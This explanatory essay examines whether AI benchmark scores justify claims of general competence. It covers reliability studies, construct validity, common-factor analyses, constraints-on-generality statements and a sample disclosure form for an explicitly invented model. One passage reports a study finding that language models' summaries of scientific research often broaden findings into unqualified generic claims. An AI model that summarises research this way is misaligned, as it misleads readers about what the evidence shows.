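An average success rate also doesn't show whether a user can tell in advance what an agent will get right. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of 100 tasks. The first always succeeds on the same 70, while the second has a 70% chance on every task. If each agent attempts every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 70 tasks and the second on about 17. A company could give the first agent the 70 tasks and keep the other 30 for its staff, but it would have to check everything the second agent did.

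Researchers at Princeton measured this kind of consistency and other aspects of reliability in more than 500 benchmark runs by 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The university's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often handled technical faults well, such as a service that failed to respond, but struggled when someone reworded the instructions. Most could not predict which tasks they would get wrong.

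Some of that last weakness came from the benchmark. In a test of simulated customer service, the answer key contained mistakes, so an agent that was rightly confident looked overconfident. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, nearly every agent scored better at predicting its own failures. The models are also about a year old or more, and they were tested only on benchmarks. The researchers say their findings agree with a growing number of reports from the field, but that is weaker evidence than measuring reliability there.

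Stable averages can hide unstable answers in simpler tests too. Reynolds cites 32 comparisons in which irrelevant text was added to benchmark questions. The average score typically changed by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions typically changed by nearly seven points, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. This instability matters a great deal to a lawyer who will ask a single question once, even though it does no harm to someone who wants to rank models.

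Princeton University researchers suggest that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work, but not to act alone. The severity of its errors also matters, since deleting a customer database does far more harm than putting a report in the wrong format. In the customer service test, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which the researchers found only by reading full records of the agents' actions.

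## From a high score to a claim of general competence

A company that tests an agent on its own customer service requests learns how well the agent handles requests like those. People who read a model announcement often conclude much more. They see high scores on a few benchmarks and decide that the model is competent in general. Hardly anyone writes this argument out, but it has to run roughly as follows:

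1. The system scored s on test B.
2. The items in B represent a domain D.
3. Success in D shows that the system has ability A.
4. Ability A governs performance in other domains.

A reader might conclude from a high benchmark score that a system is generally competent. For example, a reader who sees a score of 95% on GSM8K might assume that its problems are typical of school maths, treat success at school maths as a sign of reasoning ability, and so expect the system to do well in law, medicine and planning.

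| Premise | Evidence it needs | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| The system scored s on B | The model version, scaffold, scoring rule and margin of error | The model may have trained on the questions |
| B represents D | A definition of D and a record of how the makers chose items from it | Nobody defined D, so nobody could sample it |
| Success in D shows A | Tests that rule out other ways of succeeding | The model may rely on recall or a shortcut |
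| A governs other domains | Good results on tasks that developers did not prepare for | Scores may rise together because developers work on everything at once |

If a premise fails, the system may still be competent, but the score is no longer a good reason to think so. An evaluator can check the first premise by rerunning the test with new questions, but the other three are harder to check.

### A museum of everything

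*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that a benchmark can't measure "general" ability, because any dataset is finite, comes from a particular place and time, and reflects its makers' choices. The paper compares such benchmarks to a museum in a 1974 children's book that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. When the Muppet Grover opens a door there marked "Everything Else", he finds himself outside.

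One of their two main examples is GLUE, a set of English-language tasks that its makers presented as a test of general language understanding. The makers informally asked colleagues for proposals, received 30, and narrowed them down mainly on practical grounds, such as licensing, awkward file formats and whether existing systems still had room to improve. The final set did not explore pragmatics, the study of what speakers mean beyond their literal words, or properly test whether systems could handle negation.

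The other example is ImageNet. Its categories came from an existing dictionary-like database and ranged from particular breeds of dog to "New Zealand beach". In the 2011 version, 45% of the photographs came from the United States and 1% from China.

Companies nevertheless drew broad conclusions from such tests. When one of Microsoft's models beat the human score on SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI", a claim that assumes all four premises.

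A finite test can still be representative. The random sample of three-digit products represents the rest well because the full set is known. Raji and colleagues' case depends more on their other point, that nobody has defined the full set of tasks that make up language understanding. Benchmark makers therefore can't sample from it at random, and adding more tasks does not solve this. Raji and colleagues prefer benchmarks for concrete, limited tasks, along with audits and close study of systems' errors.

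A defender of general benchmarks could reply that we often generalise without a random sample. If a system does well on hundreds of varied tests, written by people who did not know its strengths, it would be stubborn to expect it to fail the next one. This reply is reasonable if the tests really are varied and the system's makers did not prepare for them all.

### How benchmark makers choose their questions

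Andrew Bean, who led the study of chatbots and medical advice, also led *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 specialists recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, where its questions came from and what evidence its makers gave.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks chose any of their questions at random from a defined set of tasks, and 7% relied on random sampling alone. Another 12.3% used only data that was easy to obtain, as psychologists do when they recruit undergraduates. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. About half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was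 supposed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

Taking questions from a convenient source can distort a benchmark in ways that are easy to miss. The AIME, an American maths competition, does not allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that a benchmark made of AIME questions would not predict how well a model copes with larger numbers.

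They also examined GSM8K in detail and concluded that it is a generally valid test of school maths. Its makers explained what the problems covered, wrote them from scratch and had people check them. But the makers also described it as useful for probing "informal reasoning", and said that its difficulty came from both reading comprehension and logic. Nobody had measured how much each contributed. The second premise is therefore fairly well supported for GSM8K, but the third needs more evidence than the benchmark's makers gave.

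When two of the review's specialists coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately, and the review did not include benchmarks that companies released outside academic conferences. A benchmark can also be valid even if its makers never defended it in print, so the figures show only that readers usually don't receive the evidence they need.

### What a right answer shows

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of ability already has a theory of ability, usually without stating it. The simplest theory is that ability is the share of questions a model gets right. Another is that a model either has or lacks each of several skills. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction, so a wrong answer doesn't show which skill is missing, and a right answer might be a guess. A third theory accounts for how difficult each question is and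 how well it separates strong models from weak ones, so two models with the same percentage can differ in ability if they miss different questions.

Most theories of this kind come from testing people and treat mistakes as random slips. Jo and Wilson object that AI models often make systematic mistakes, for example when a question has unusual wording or formatting. Averaging over more questions removes random slips but not systematic mistakes.

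A benchmark can also measure a different ability from the one it is named after. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks that measure the same ability should rank the models in much the same order, and should agree more closely than benchmarks that measure different abilities.

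BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, did not fit this pattern. A typical question describes Maria and John, who go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that is simply bad at reasoning. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. A developer who reports only BBQ accuracy may therefore present better reasoning as lower bias.

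Whether two benchmarks were scored the same way was a better predictor of how closely their rankings agreed than whether they were meant to measure the same thing. The comparison covered only tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal to answer harmful requests.

The most important result here is that rankings on "reasoning" benchmarks agreed with rankings on "knowledge" benchmarks about as closely as the reasoning rankings agreed with each other. Desai and colleagues conclude that these tests may not measure separate abilities. If so, a high score on a reasoning test is poor evidence of reasoning in particular, which weakens the third premise. But the result supports the fourth premise, because whatever the tests measure seems to extend beyond one kind of question.

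### One factor behind many scores

Other studies have found the same pattern on a larger scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks from different categories, such as maths and coding, as between benchmarks from the same category.

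Psychologists have known a similar pattern for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a general intelligence lay behind all of them. Researchers now look for a common factor, meaning a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among different test scores. They fit an equation of this form:

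Model's score on a benchmark = loading × general factor + remainder

Each model has one value of the general factor, and each benchmark has one loading, which shows how closely its scores follow the factor. The remainder covers everything else, including chance and skills specific to the benchmark.

The share of variation that one dimension accounts for depends on the correlations. In the simplest case, k benchmarks all have the same correlation r with each other, and the largest dimension accounts for this share:

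Share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With ten benchmarks and a correlation of 0.7, one factor explains 73% of the variation. Finding that one factor explains about three quarters of the variation is therefore much the same as finding that benchmarks correlate at about 0.7, so the two results don't count as separate evidence.

Recent estimates of how much of the variation in models' benchmark scores lies along a single dimension range from about half to three quarters. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one dimension accounted for 75% of the variation. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, but finds that up to three dimensions were larger than chance would produce. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports about half,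 using the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 39 benchmarks. Many models had not taken every benchmark, so Epoch filled the gaps with estimates based on the most similar cases, which may have made the data look more orderly. In people, the largest dimension typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation.

Estimates of ability can also predict results on a different test. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) divided mathematics into 35 narrow abilities and estimated them for 41 models. They then used these estimates to predict which questions the models would answer correctly on other maths benchmarks. Given one correct answer and one wrong one, their method rated the correct one as more likely to be right 77% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that results carry over from one maths test to another, but not that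 they carry over to law or medicine.

### What the common factor leaves open

A strong correlation can come from comparing very unequal subjects. If a school gave a reading test and a long jump to all its pupils from age 6 to 18, the two results would correlate strongly, because older pupils do better at both. Among the twelve-year-olds alone, there might be no correlation. Epoch AI warns of the same effect in its own data. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. The correlation may therefore be little help to someone choosing between this year's leading models, which are much closer in ability.

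Models share data and methods, so hundreds of them amount to far fewer independent cases. Desai and colleagues partly allowed for this by treating each family of models as a unit when calculating margins of error, but different families may still have learned from much of the same text.

A model's size could raise all its scores at once. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 4,395 open models on 19 tasks and found an average correlation between tasks of 0.64. After he removed the part of each score that size predicted, the correlation fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the common factor but probably not most of it. The adjustment was rough, because size predicted only 12% to 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task, and he did not adjust for training data. His analysis suggested five factors instead of one.

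The reason the scores rise together matters when the next test is unlike the ones that developers had in mind. For more similar tests, it may be enough to know that they do. If large models do better at everything, then a high score suggests a large model, which will probably do well on the next test too.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But a high-scoring model given a task nobody had prepared for would probably do well in the deep world and might fail in the contingent one.

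Epoch found what it calls weak evidence for the contingent world in the second-largest dimension of its data, which was only borderline significant. Models high on this dimension were relatively good at agentic tasks and relatively bad at vision and advanced maths. Nearly all were versions of Claude, so Epoch called the dimension "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced maths. A better test would use an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual. Outsiders can't easily build one because they don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell what would be unusual for them.

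Even if a single factor explained all the variation in models' scores, a model that ranked high on it could be bad at some tasks. Suppose three models score 60%, 75% and 90% on coding, and 10%, 15% and 20% on reading clocks. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor accounts for all the variation, but the model that scores highest on coding misreads four clocks out of five. The factor describes how the models differ from one another, so an evaluator has to look at a model's separate scores to find its strengths and weaknesses.

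An index built from the factor has the same limitation. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the Epoch Capabilities Index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same gain in ability as the step from 115 to 130. The size of the steps depends on the statistical model's assumptions. A steady rise in the index is good evidence of higher benchmark scores, but it doesn't mean that ability is growing steadily.

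The factor also depends on which tests the researchers include. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one early study of language models found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) while another found only one. It argues that such analysis needs tests covering most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists spent decades assembling such a set for people, and AI may need a different one. Most existing benchmarks use tasks that can be done on a screen and marked cheaply, so a factor common to them may not extend to work in general.

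A weaker version of the fourth premise survives these objections. A model that beats its rivals on many varied benchmarks will probably beat most of them on another similar benchmark. A claim of general competence is stronger, because it concerns how well a system does, not just whether it does better than others, and it covers tasks unlike any benchmark. Trials with real users have found large gaps in competence on such tasks, even for models with excellent scores.

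### Findings that need no population

Some claims do not depend on a representative sample. *In defense of external invalidity* (Mook, 1983) argues that psychologists often dismiss good experiments for failing to generalise when the researchers never meant them to. An experiment may test whether a theory's prediction comes true in the laboratory, or it may show only that something can happen, which can be interesting even if it rarely does.

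One of his examples was Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys. Harlow gave them a choice between a wire "mother" that provided milk and a soft cloth one that did not, and they spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one. The monkeys had grown up in captivity, and wild monkeys never face such a choice. But a leading theory held that infants become attached to their mothers because mothers feed them, so it predicted that the monkeys would prefer the wire one. The result counted against the theory even though the monkeys were not a representative sample.

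Sherman (2024), in *There Is Nothing WEIRD About Basic Research*, used Mook's argument to oppose the growing pressure on psychologists to recruit diverse samples. He agrees that a programme to stop teenagers smoking needs testing on the kinds of teenagers who will receive it. But he argues that a study testing a theory can use whoever is convenient, just as biologists use genetically identical mice. If the theory is right, the predicted effect should appear in these participants, here and now.

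Sherman thinks much of the trouble comes from careless wording. Suppose students who count backwards by thirteens while judging a stranger rely more on stereotypes than students who don't count. Psychologists often describe such a result by writing that "people stereotype more when they are under cognitive load" (when their minds are busy). Sherman admits he has often done so himself. He recommends writing instead that the data are consistent with the theory that people stereotype more under cognitive load.

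The new sentence is more accurate, but it still refers to "people". If the theory covers everyone, a convenience sample, such as one group of students, is more useful for refuting it than for confirming it. A failed prediction in that group is a serious problem for the theory, while a successful one is only modest support.

Sherman's best answer is that a finding can generalise to new groups if its mechanism is well understood. In one experiment, researchers led Toronto students to behave in either a pro- or an anti-environmental way. Students with weak opinions then shifted their attitudes to match their behaviour, but students with firm opinions did not. The same shift should occur in any group with weak opinions, even if its members are otherwise unlike the Toronto students. Similarly, if researchers knew how an AI model solves a problem, they would know which other problems the same method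 would work on.

In *Inconvenience is inevitable in building a better psychology*, an earlier version of their reply, Kroupin, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2025) say that psychology advances through both discovery and generalisation, and agree that convenience samples serve discovery well. But they want researchers to say how far a finding is likely to generalise even when the study did not aim to generalise, because readers will need to interpret the result and may try to apply it. This seems right where a finding is likely to be used outside the laboratory. Adding such a statement takes researchers little effort, and Sherman agrees that readers often see a version of the claim that is too broad.

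### What an AI proof establishes

In 2026, AI systems produced computer-checked proofs that settled famous open problems in mathematics. Each is an existence result in Mook's sense, because it shows that a particular system, with its scaffold and any human help it received, can solve a problem that human mathematicians had not solved. This disproves the claim that no AI could do so, even though nobody chose the problem at random.

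Such a proof also avoids several weaknesses of benchmark scores. The model can't have memorised a published solution, because none existed, though its training data may have contained some of the ideas. A proof checker verifies every step, so the success can't be due to lenient marking, although people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. The model also can't produce a long proof by guessing, whereas it can guess the answer to a four-option question a quarter of the time. One proof is therefore much better evidence of mathematical ability than one right answer on a test.

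A proof does not show how often the system succeeds. If one company tries two open problems and solves one, while another tries 1,000 and solves one, their announcements could be identical, although their success rates are 50% and 0.1%. The proof also does not show which part of the system made the difference. If thousands of agents worked on it for days, someone who sends a single question to the same model is using a far less powerful system.

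The proof is also evidence about mathematics, where a program can flag errors in the system's steps. A lawyer or a nurse seldom gets such clear and immediate feedback. A reader would still need the fourth premise to infer general competence from the proof. Proofs in several unrelated areas of mathematics would support a claim of broad mathematical ability, especially if developers also listed the problems their systems had failed to solve.

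For some decisions, a single case is enough. A bank that wants to know whether an AI system could break into its network should worry after one success, even if the system's average score is low.

### Failures generalise badly too

A failure is also an existence result, since it refutes any claim that a model never fails. Critics often go further and conclude that the model, or AI in general, lacks the ability. That conclusion rests on premises similar to the enthusiasts', namely that the failed items represent a domain and that failing them shows a lack of ability. Critics also face an extra difficulty, because a confusing prompt, a limit on answer length, a marking error or a missing tool can each make a capable model fail, whereas few accidents can make an incapable one succeed at something hard.

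In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), the computer scientist Samuel Bowman warned that researchers trying to counter hype had begun to understate what language systems could do. One of his examples was a 2017 study in which adding an irrelevant sentence to a passage badly misled reading-comprehension systems. Researchers kept citing it as evidence about the technology in general, although newer systems coped much better. Bowman feared that such claims would make researchers less credible when they warned about real harms, and leave society less prepared for more powerful systems.

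The best-known recent dispute began in June 2025 with Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*, co-written by Mirzadeh, who had led the work on altered maths problems. The paper tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle, making each one steadily harder, and found that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain point. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 discs take 31 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767.

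Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed an AI model as co-author. He pointed out that the longest solutions would not fit within the models' output limits, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible, so the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve them. The models could write a short program to print the Hanoi moves when he asked for one. Lawsen later said that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but the point about impossible puzzles was correct.

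Another reply, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), repeated some of the tests. When given only solvable river-crossing puzzles, a reasoning model could handle more than 100 pairs of travellers. It still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, which take only 255 moves, so the output limit cannot explain all the failures. Apple's team had found a real weakness in the models of early 2025, which struggled to carry out a long procedure without mistakes. The word "illusion" in their title suggests a much broader weakness, and four puzzles were too few to support that claim.

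Scores on Humanity's Last Exam show how quickly evidence of a model's failure can become outdated. When Phan and colleagues introduced this set of expert-level questions from many disciplines in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with access to tools. The tools may account for some of the rise. The first score was also low partly because the exam's makers had kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong. That score was a fair measure of those models on those questions, but a poor guide to how far AI was from expert knowledge, and an even worse guide to how long the gap would last.

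## What a disclosure should say and whether it helps

A reader who sees a low score on Humanity's Last Exam may not know how its makers chose the questions. Psychologists also struggle to get such details from a paper's method section to the people who read its conclusion. *Constraints on Generality (COG)* (Simons, Shoda and Lindsay, 2017) proposed that every research paper include a constraints-on-generality statement, which names the population the authors expect their result to cover and justifies that expectation.

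### Naming a population and defending it

The statement covers participants, materials, procedures and the historical moment. A method section might record that the participants were students at the University of Illinois, but psychologists usually believe that the result holds for students in general, for all adults, or even for all mammals. Simons and colleagues want them to say which group they mean and to give a reason, which can be direct evidence or a theory. If the reason is only a theory, readers should treat the wider claim as not yet supported.

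Simons wrote a sample statement for his own study of bridge players. Before each session at a club, the players predicted how they would do against the other pairs. They were too optimistic, even though they accurately remembered their earlier scores. Simons expects the same of people who play other games of skill against regular opponents, because researchers have found similar overconfidence in many groups, including chess players. But bridge also involves luck, so players may combine overly optimistic predictions with accurate memories only in games that mix luck with skill. Anyone repeating the study should test players of mixed ability in their usual game, without letting them see each other's predictions.

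A conventional list of limitations is much safer for its authors. If Simons had written only that his participants were bridge players and that future research should study other groups, any later result would have been compatible with that. With the full statement, if players at a similar club turn out not to be overconfident, he can't dismiss the result because it came from a different club. A follow-up, *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018), points out that researchers often can't settle afterwards whether a replication was close enough to the original, because they can interpret any difference in procedure as important or trivial. The original authors can prevent this by stating in advance which differences they expect to matter.

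Nobody can list every detail that might matter, so Simons and colleagues ask authors to disclose known limits, limits tied to the subject (such as an approaching election in a study of party loyalty), and anything else that other experts would suspect. Authors then add a stock sentence saying they have no reason to think anything else makes a difference. This sentence is the weakest part of the proposal, because a researcher who has never looked for other influences can honestly write it too.

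A disclosure is most useful when its details are specific to the study. In an experiment by Lindsay's team, many students came to falsely remember putting slime in a teacher's desk at primary school. In his sample statement for that study, Lindsay notes that one researcher did all the interviews and was, he thinks, particularly good at making the suggestions convincing. He also warns readers not to use the study's figures to estimate how often people falsely remember childhood abuse.

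### How readers take a general claim

"Language models can reason" is a generic claim, an unquantified statement that names no sample or limits. In 2019 Jasmine DeJesus and three colleagues reported that 89% of 1,149 psychology articles had at least one generic claim in their summaries. Maureen Callanan, a developmental psychologist on the team, told UC Santa Cruz (2019) that such wording turns a report on one group of five-year-olds into a claim about all five-year-olds. Readers judged findings to be more important when they were worded generically. The 89% does not measure how many articles claimed too much, because it includes articles with only one generic, and some generics are justified.

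*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine, rated how widely 18 conclusions from recent journals applied. One conclusion was that statins reduce the risk of serious heart problems. Each reader saw a conclusion in one of three forms: as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". The five-point scale ran from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Compared with the generic form, the past tense lowered ratings by an average of 0.36 points and hedging by 0.30.

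Careful wording therefore helps a little, but it helps experts more than laypeople. Psychologists read generics more narrowly than laypeople did, rating them 0.32 points lower, and the past tense reduced psychologists' ratings by 0.49 points more than laypeople's. A psychologist may write a generic assuming that readers will supply the limits themselves, but many readers won't. Peters and colleagues recruited mainly in Western Europe and North America, so readers elsewhere may respond differently.

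Authors seem to risk little by writing narrowly. Readers rated past-tense claims slightly more credible and slightly less impactful than generics, with a difference of 0.05 points on each measure. *Generics in science communication* also reports that 64% of people preferred "this study suggests" for a typical finding. Only 6% chose the bare generic, whereas ChatGPT-5 chose it 52% of the time.

That preference matters because many people now learn about research from a chatbot. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models' summaries of abstracts were about twice as likely as the abstracts to contain a broad conclusion, most often because the model had replaced a quantified finding with a generic. Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared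 with a plain request for a summary. Three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Authors should put the most important limits in the same sentence as the result, because a summary can easily leave out a separate section on generality. Even a number in that sentence may be left out, though.

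### More careful claims about much the same people

The fourth prediction was that claims about AI would go beyond the samples behind them, and their wording would improve before the sampling did. Psychology now has better evidence of this pattern. *Diversity, Openness, and Generality in Practice* examined 728 articles published in *Psychological Science* from 2019 to 2024. Over those years, authors became more restrained in their conclusions and justified their sample sizes better. They made limited progress in recruiting people from more countries, cultures and social classes, and many did not report their participants' backgrounds throughout the period. The audit covers only one leading journal and cannot show whether constraints-on-generality statements caused the restraint.

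A single sentence can also limit one claim to its sample and generalise another too far. In *Why do we forget?*, Haas, Hering and colleagues (2026) had 102 distance-learning psychology students in Switzerland keep diaries of things they planned to do. The abstract reports that "within the present sampling frame" forgetting accounted for only about 10% to 14% of the plans that people failed to carry out. The same sentence then concludes that motives and circumstances are the main reasons plans fail in daily life, without mentioning students. Haas and colleagues had some support for this, because answers from 112 adults in someone else's online survey largely matched the students' data. A constraints-on-generality statement would have put that evidence next to the wider claim.

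The Replication Index blog essay *It is OK to be a WEIRD science* complains that such caution has become a ritual. Psychologists still test a theory about everyone on a WEIRD sample, but now they end with an apologetic paragraph urging somebody else to study other populations. The essay recommends naming the population studied and claiming nothing beyond it. Taken literally, this is too strict, since a clinic could never use results from last year's patients to treat this year's. Simons and colleagues' version is better because it lets authors extend a result if they defend the extension. Still, the complaint is a fair warning that any compulsory passage can reassure readers without telling them anything.

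The first half of the prediction holds in AI. Peters and Carman's review found that most studies of explainable AI drew unrestricted conclusions about people. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* describes companies that test models on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then claim the models show broader "reasoning" or "understanding".

The second half of the prediction is undecided and may be wrong. Within a few years, evaluators have produced tests in dozens of languages, tasks for agents on simulated phones, and results on employees' own requests. If claims stayed as broad over those years, sampling improved first. To find out, someone could draw 100 benchmark papers at random from each year since 2020 and record how broad the claims in their abstracts are and how many languages, users and kinds of task their tests cover.

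### What evaluators have to report now

Official guidance on AI evaluation has begun to deal with overbroad claims. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for testing language models on benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices cover choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. One of the nine practices is titled "Report Qualified Claims".

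The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) welcomes that practice but objects that NIST wrote the draft for technical readers, although insurers and regulators also rely on evaluation results. It also criticises the draft for treating an evaluation as a single event and giving no advice on when to repeat it. The comment period closed in March, and in July an international network of government evaluators was still citing the draft.

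The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asks evaluators to define exactly what they are measuring, acknowledge what they have left out, and make the test resemble real use as far as is practical. But the network put the interpretation of results outside the document's scope, which is when people usually turn a narrow score into a broad claim.

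The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. It requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. (Internal validity is whether a study supports its conclusion about the cases it examined.) A company therefore has to provide evidence that its results extend beyond the test, not just describe the test. But results can extend to some people, tasks and settings and not to others. A set of biology questions might be a good guide to how much a model would help a trained biologist but a poor guide to how much it would help a novice. A company therefore has to name the people, tasks and settings it has in mind before it can demonstrate external validity.

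Companies' own reports vary in what they include. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a published reporting standard. The comparison covered tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Each report had useful details that the other two lacked, so a reader could not fully compare the three models' tests.

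The most ambitious proposal for disclosure outside company reports is a public database. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathers more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and provides software that flags missing information. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the limit on answer length. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both tested a model on the same benchmark, the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

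The benchmarks themselves were also poorly documented. The typical one filled about 3 of the 28 fields in the database. That figure probably understates the documentation, because Reuel and colleagues had a detailed description on file for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, and some of the missing information may be in papers that the software had not processed.

The cards include three plain-language notes on each benchmark, headed "What it measures", "Main caveat" and "Intended for". These would help a reader who knows a benchmark only by name. But they describe the benchmark, not a company's claim about it, so a company that announces a score on 500 maths problems would get the same notes as one that announces "human-level reasoning" on the same evidence.

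### One claim, rewritten

A short disclosure form could combine Simons and colleagues' commitments with the details required for AI tests. For example, a company might announce that "Tern 4 gives expert-level answers to pension questions". The model, the test and the figures below are invented.

| Field | What the company would write |
|---|---|
| Claim | With a search tool, Tern 4 answers most emailed pension questions correctly. It got 264 of 300 right, or 88% (95% interval: 84% to 92%). |
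| Target population | Questions in English that savers will email to one British advice service over the next six months, except those that need account details |
| Choice of items | A random draw of 300 from the 10,000 eligible emails of 2025, with no more than one per saver |
| What varied | The wording (staff paraphrased 100 of the questions) and the date (another 100 emails came from summer 2026) |
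| What stayed fixed | The prompt, the search tool, the language, the two pension advisers who marked the answers, and the format of one question and one reply |
| Evidence for each extension | Other wording: 87 of 100 right before paraphrasing, 85 after. Newer questions: 86 of 100 right. Other languages, longer conversations, other advice services and effects on savers' decisions: none. |
| Known failures | Only 10 of 25 answers were right when the saver had worked abroad. |
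| Model version and review date | Version of 3 September 2026, tested in October. Review by 6 April 2027, or sooner if the model, the search tool or pension law changes. |

The company would then have to rewrite its announcement:

- Before: "Tern 4 gives expert-level answers to pension questions."
- After: "In October 2026, Tern 4 with a search tool correctly answered 88% of a random sample of English pension questions from one British advice service's inbox, but only 10 of 25 from people who had worked abroad."

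The disclosure no longer includes "expert-level" because no adviser answered the same questions. If the service's advisers had answered them and got 85% right, the company could have reported that comparison instead. The failures belong in the main sentence because they affect what people should do. For example, a saver who worked in Spain for ten years now has a good reason to phone a human adviser.

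The interval of 84% to 92% is appropriate here because the company drew its questions at random from a known set. It therefore describes what NIST calls generalised accuracy, for emails like those of 2025. Applying it to next year's emails is a further step, which the 100 newer questions support only roughly. Getting 86 of those right gives an interval of 79% to 93%.

Most benchmarks' questions do not represent a defined set. For GPQA-Diamond, the accurate entry under "target population" would be that the questions do not represent any defined set, because its makers filtered them by who could answer them. A company could still publish its model's score and rank on those questions, but it would need other evidence to claim that the model is good at science.

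A company could also cheat by choosing the target population after seeing the results. If Tern 4 had done badly on questions about divorce, the company might decide that divorce was never part of its target. The remedy is to write the first three fields before running the test and publish them with a date, which psychologists call preregistration. Reuel and colleagues' database has a field for a link to such a plan, but it was empty for every benchmark.

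### Tests that a form cannot replace

An honest disclosure form may only record that nobody has done the important test. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights group, examined whether several language models would steer home buyers towards different neighbourhoods according to race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that existing benchmarks were not designed to detect this. When NFHA staff read the raw outputs, they also found invented information and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. A developer could truthfully write "not tested for racial steering" without making home buyers any safer. NFHA and 17 co-signing organisations therefore ask for new benchmarks in areas such as housing and lending, along with field tests and monitoring after release.

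A developer also cannot describe a workplace it has never seen. The makers of Tern 4 don't know that one pension firm's customers have mostly worked abroad, or that another firm has replaced the search tool with its own. As with the law firm and its research product, whoever deploys the model has to supply this evidence. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) offers a method for doing so, in which an organisation designs an assessment around its own goals. The developer's form would still save the pension firm some work, because the entries marked "none" are a list of things to test first.

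### Who would fill it in?

If the evaluators kept good notes, completing the form might take an afternoon. But Reuel and colleagues observe that people have not widely adopted earlier documentation of this kind, partly because it means rewriting the same information for another document. Their solution is to fill in the cards automatically from published sources. This should work for settings and scores, but software can't extract a target population that nobody has written down.

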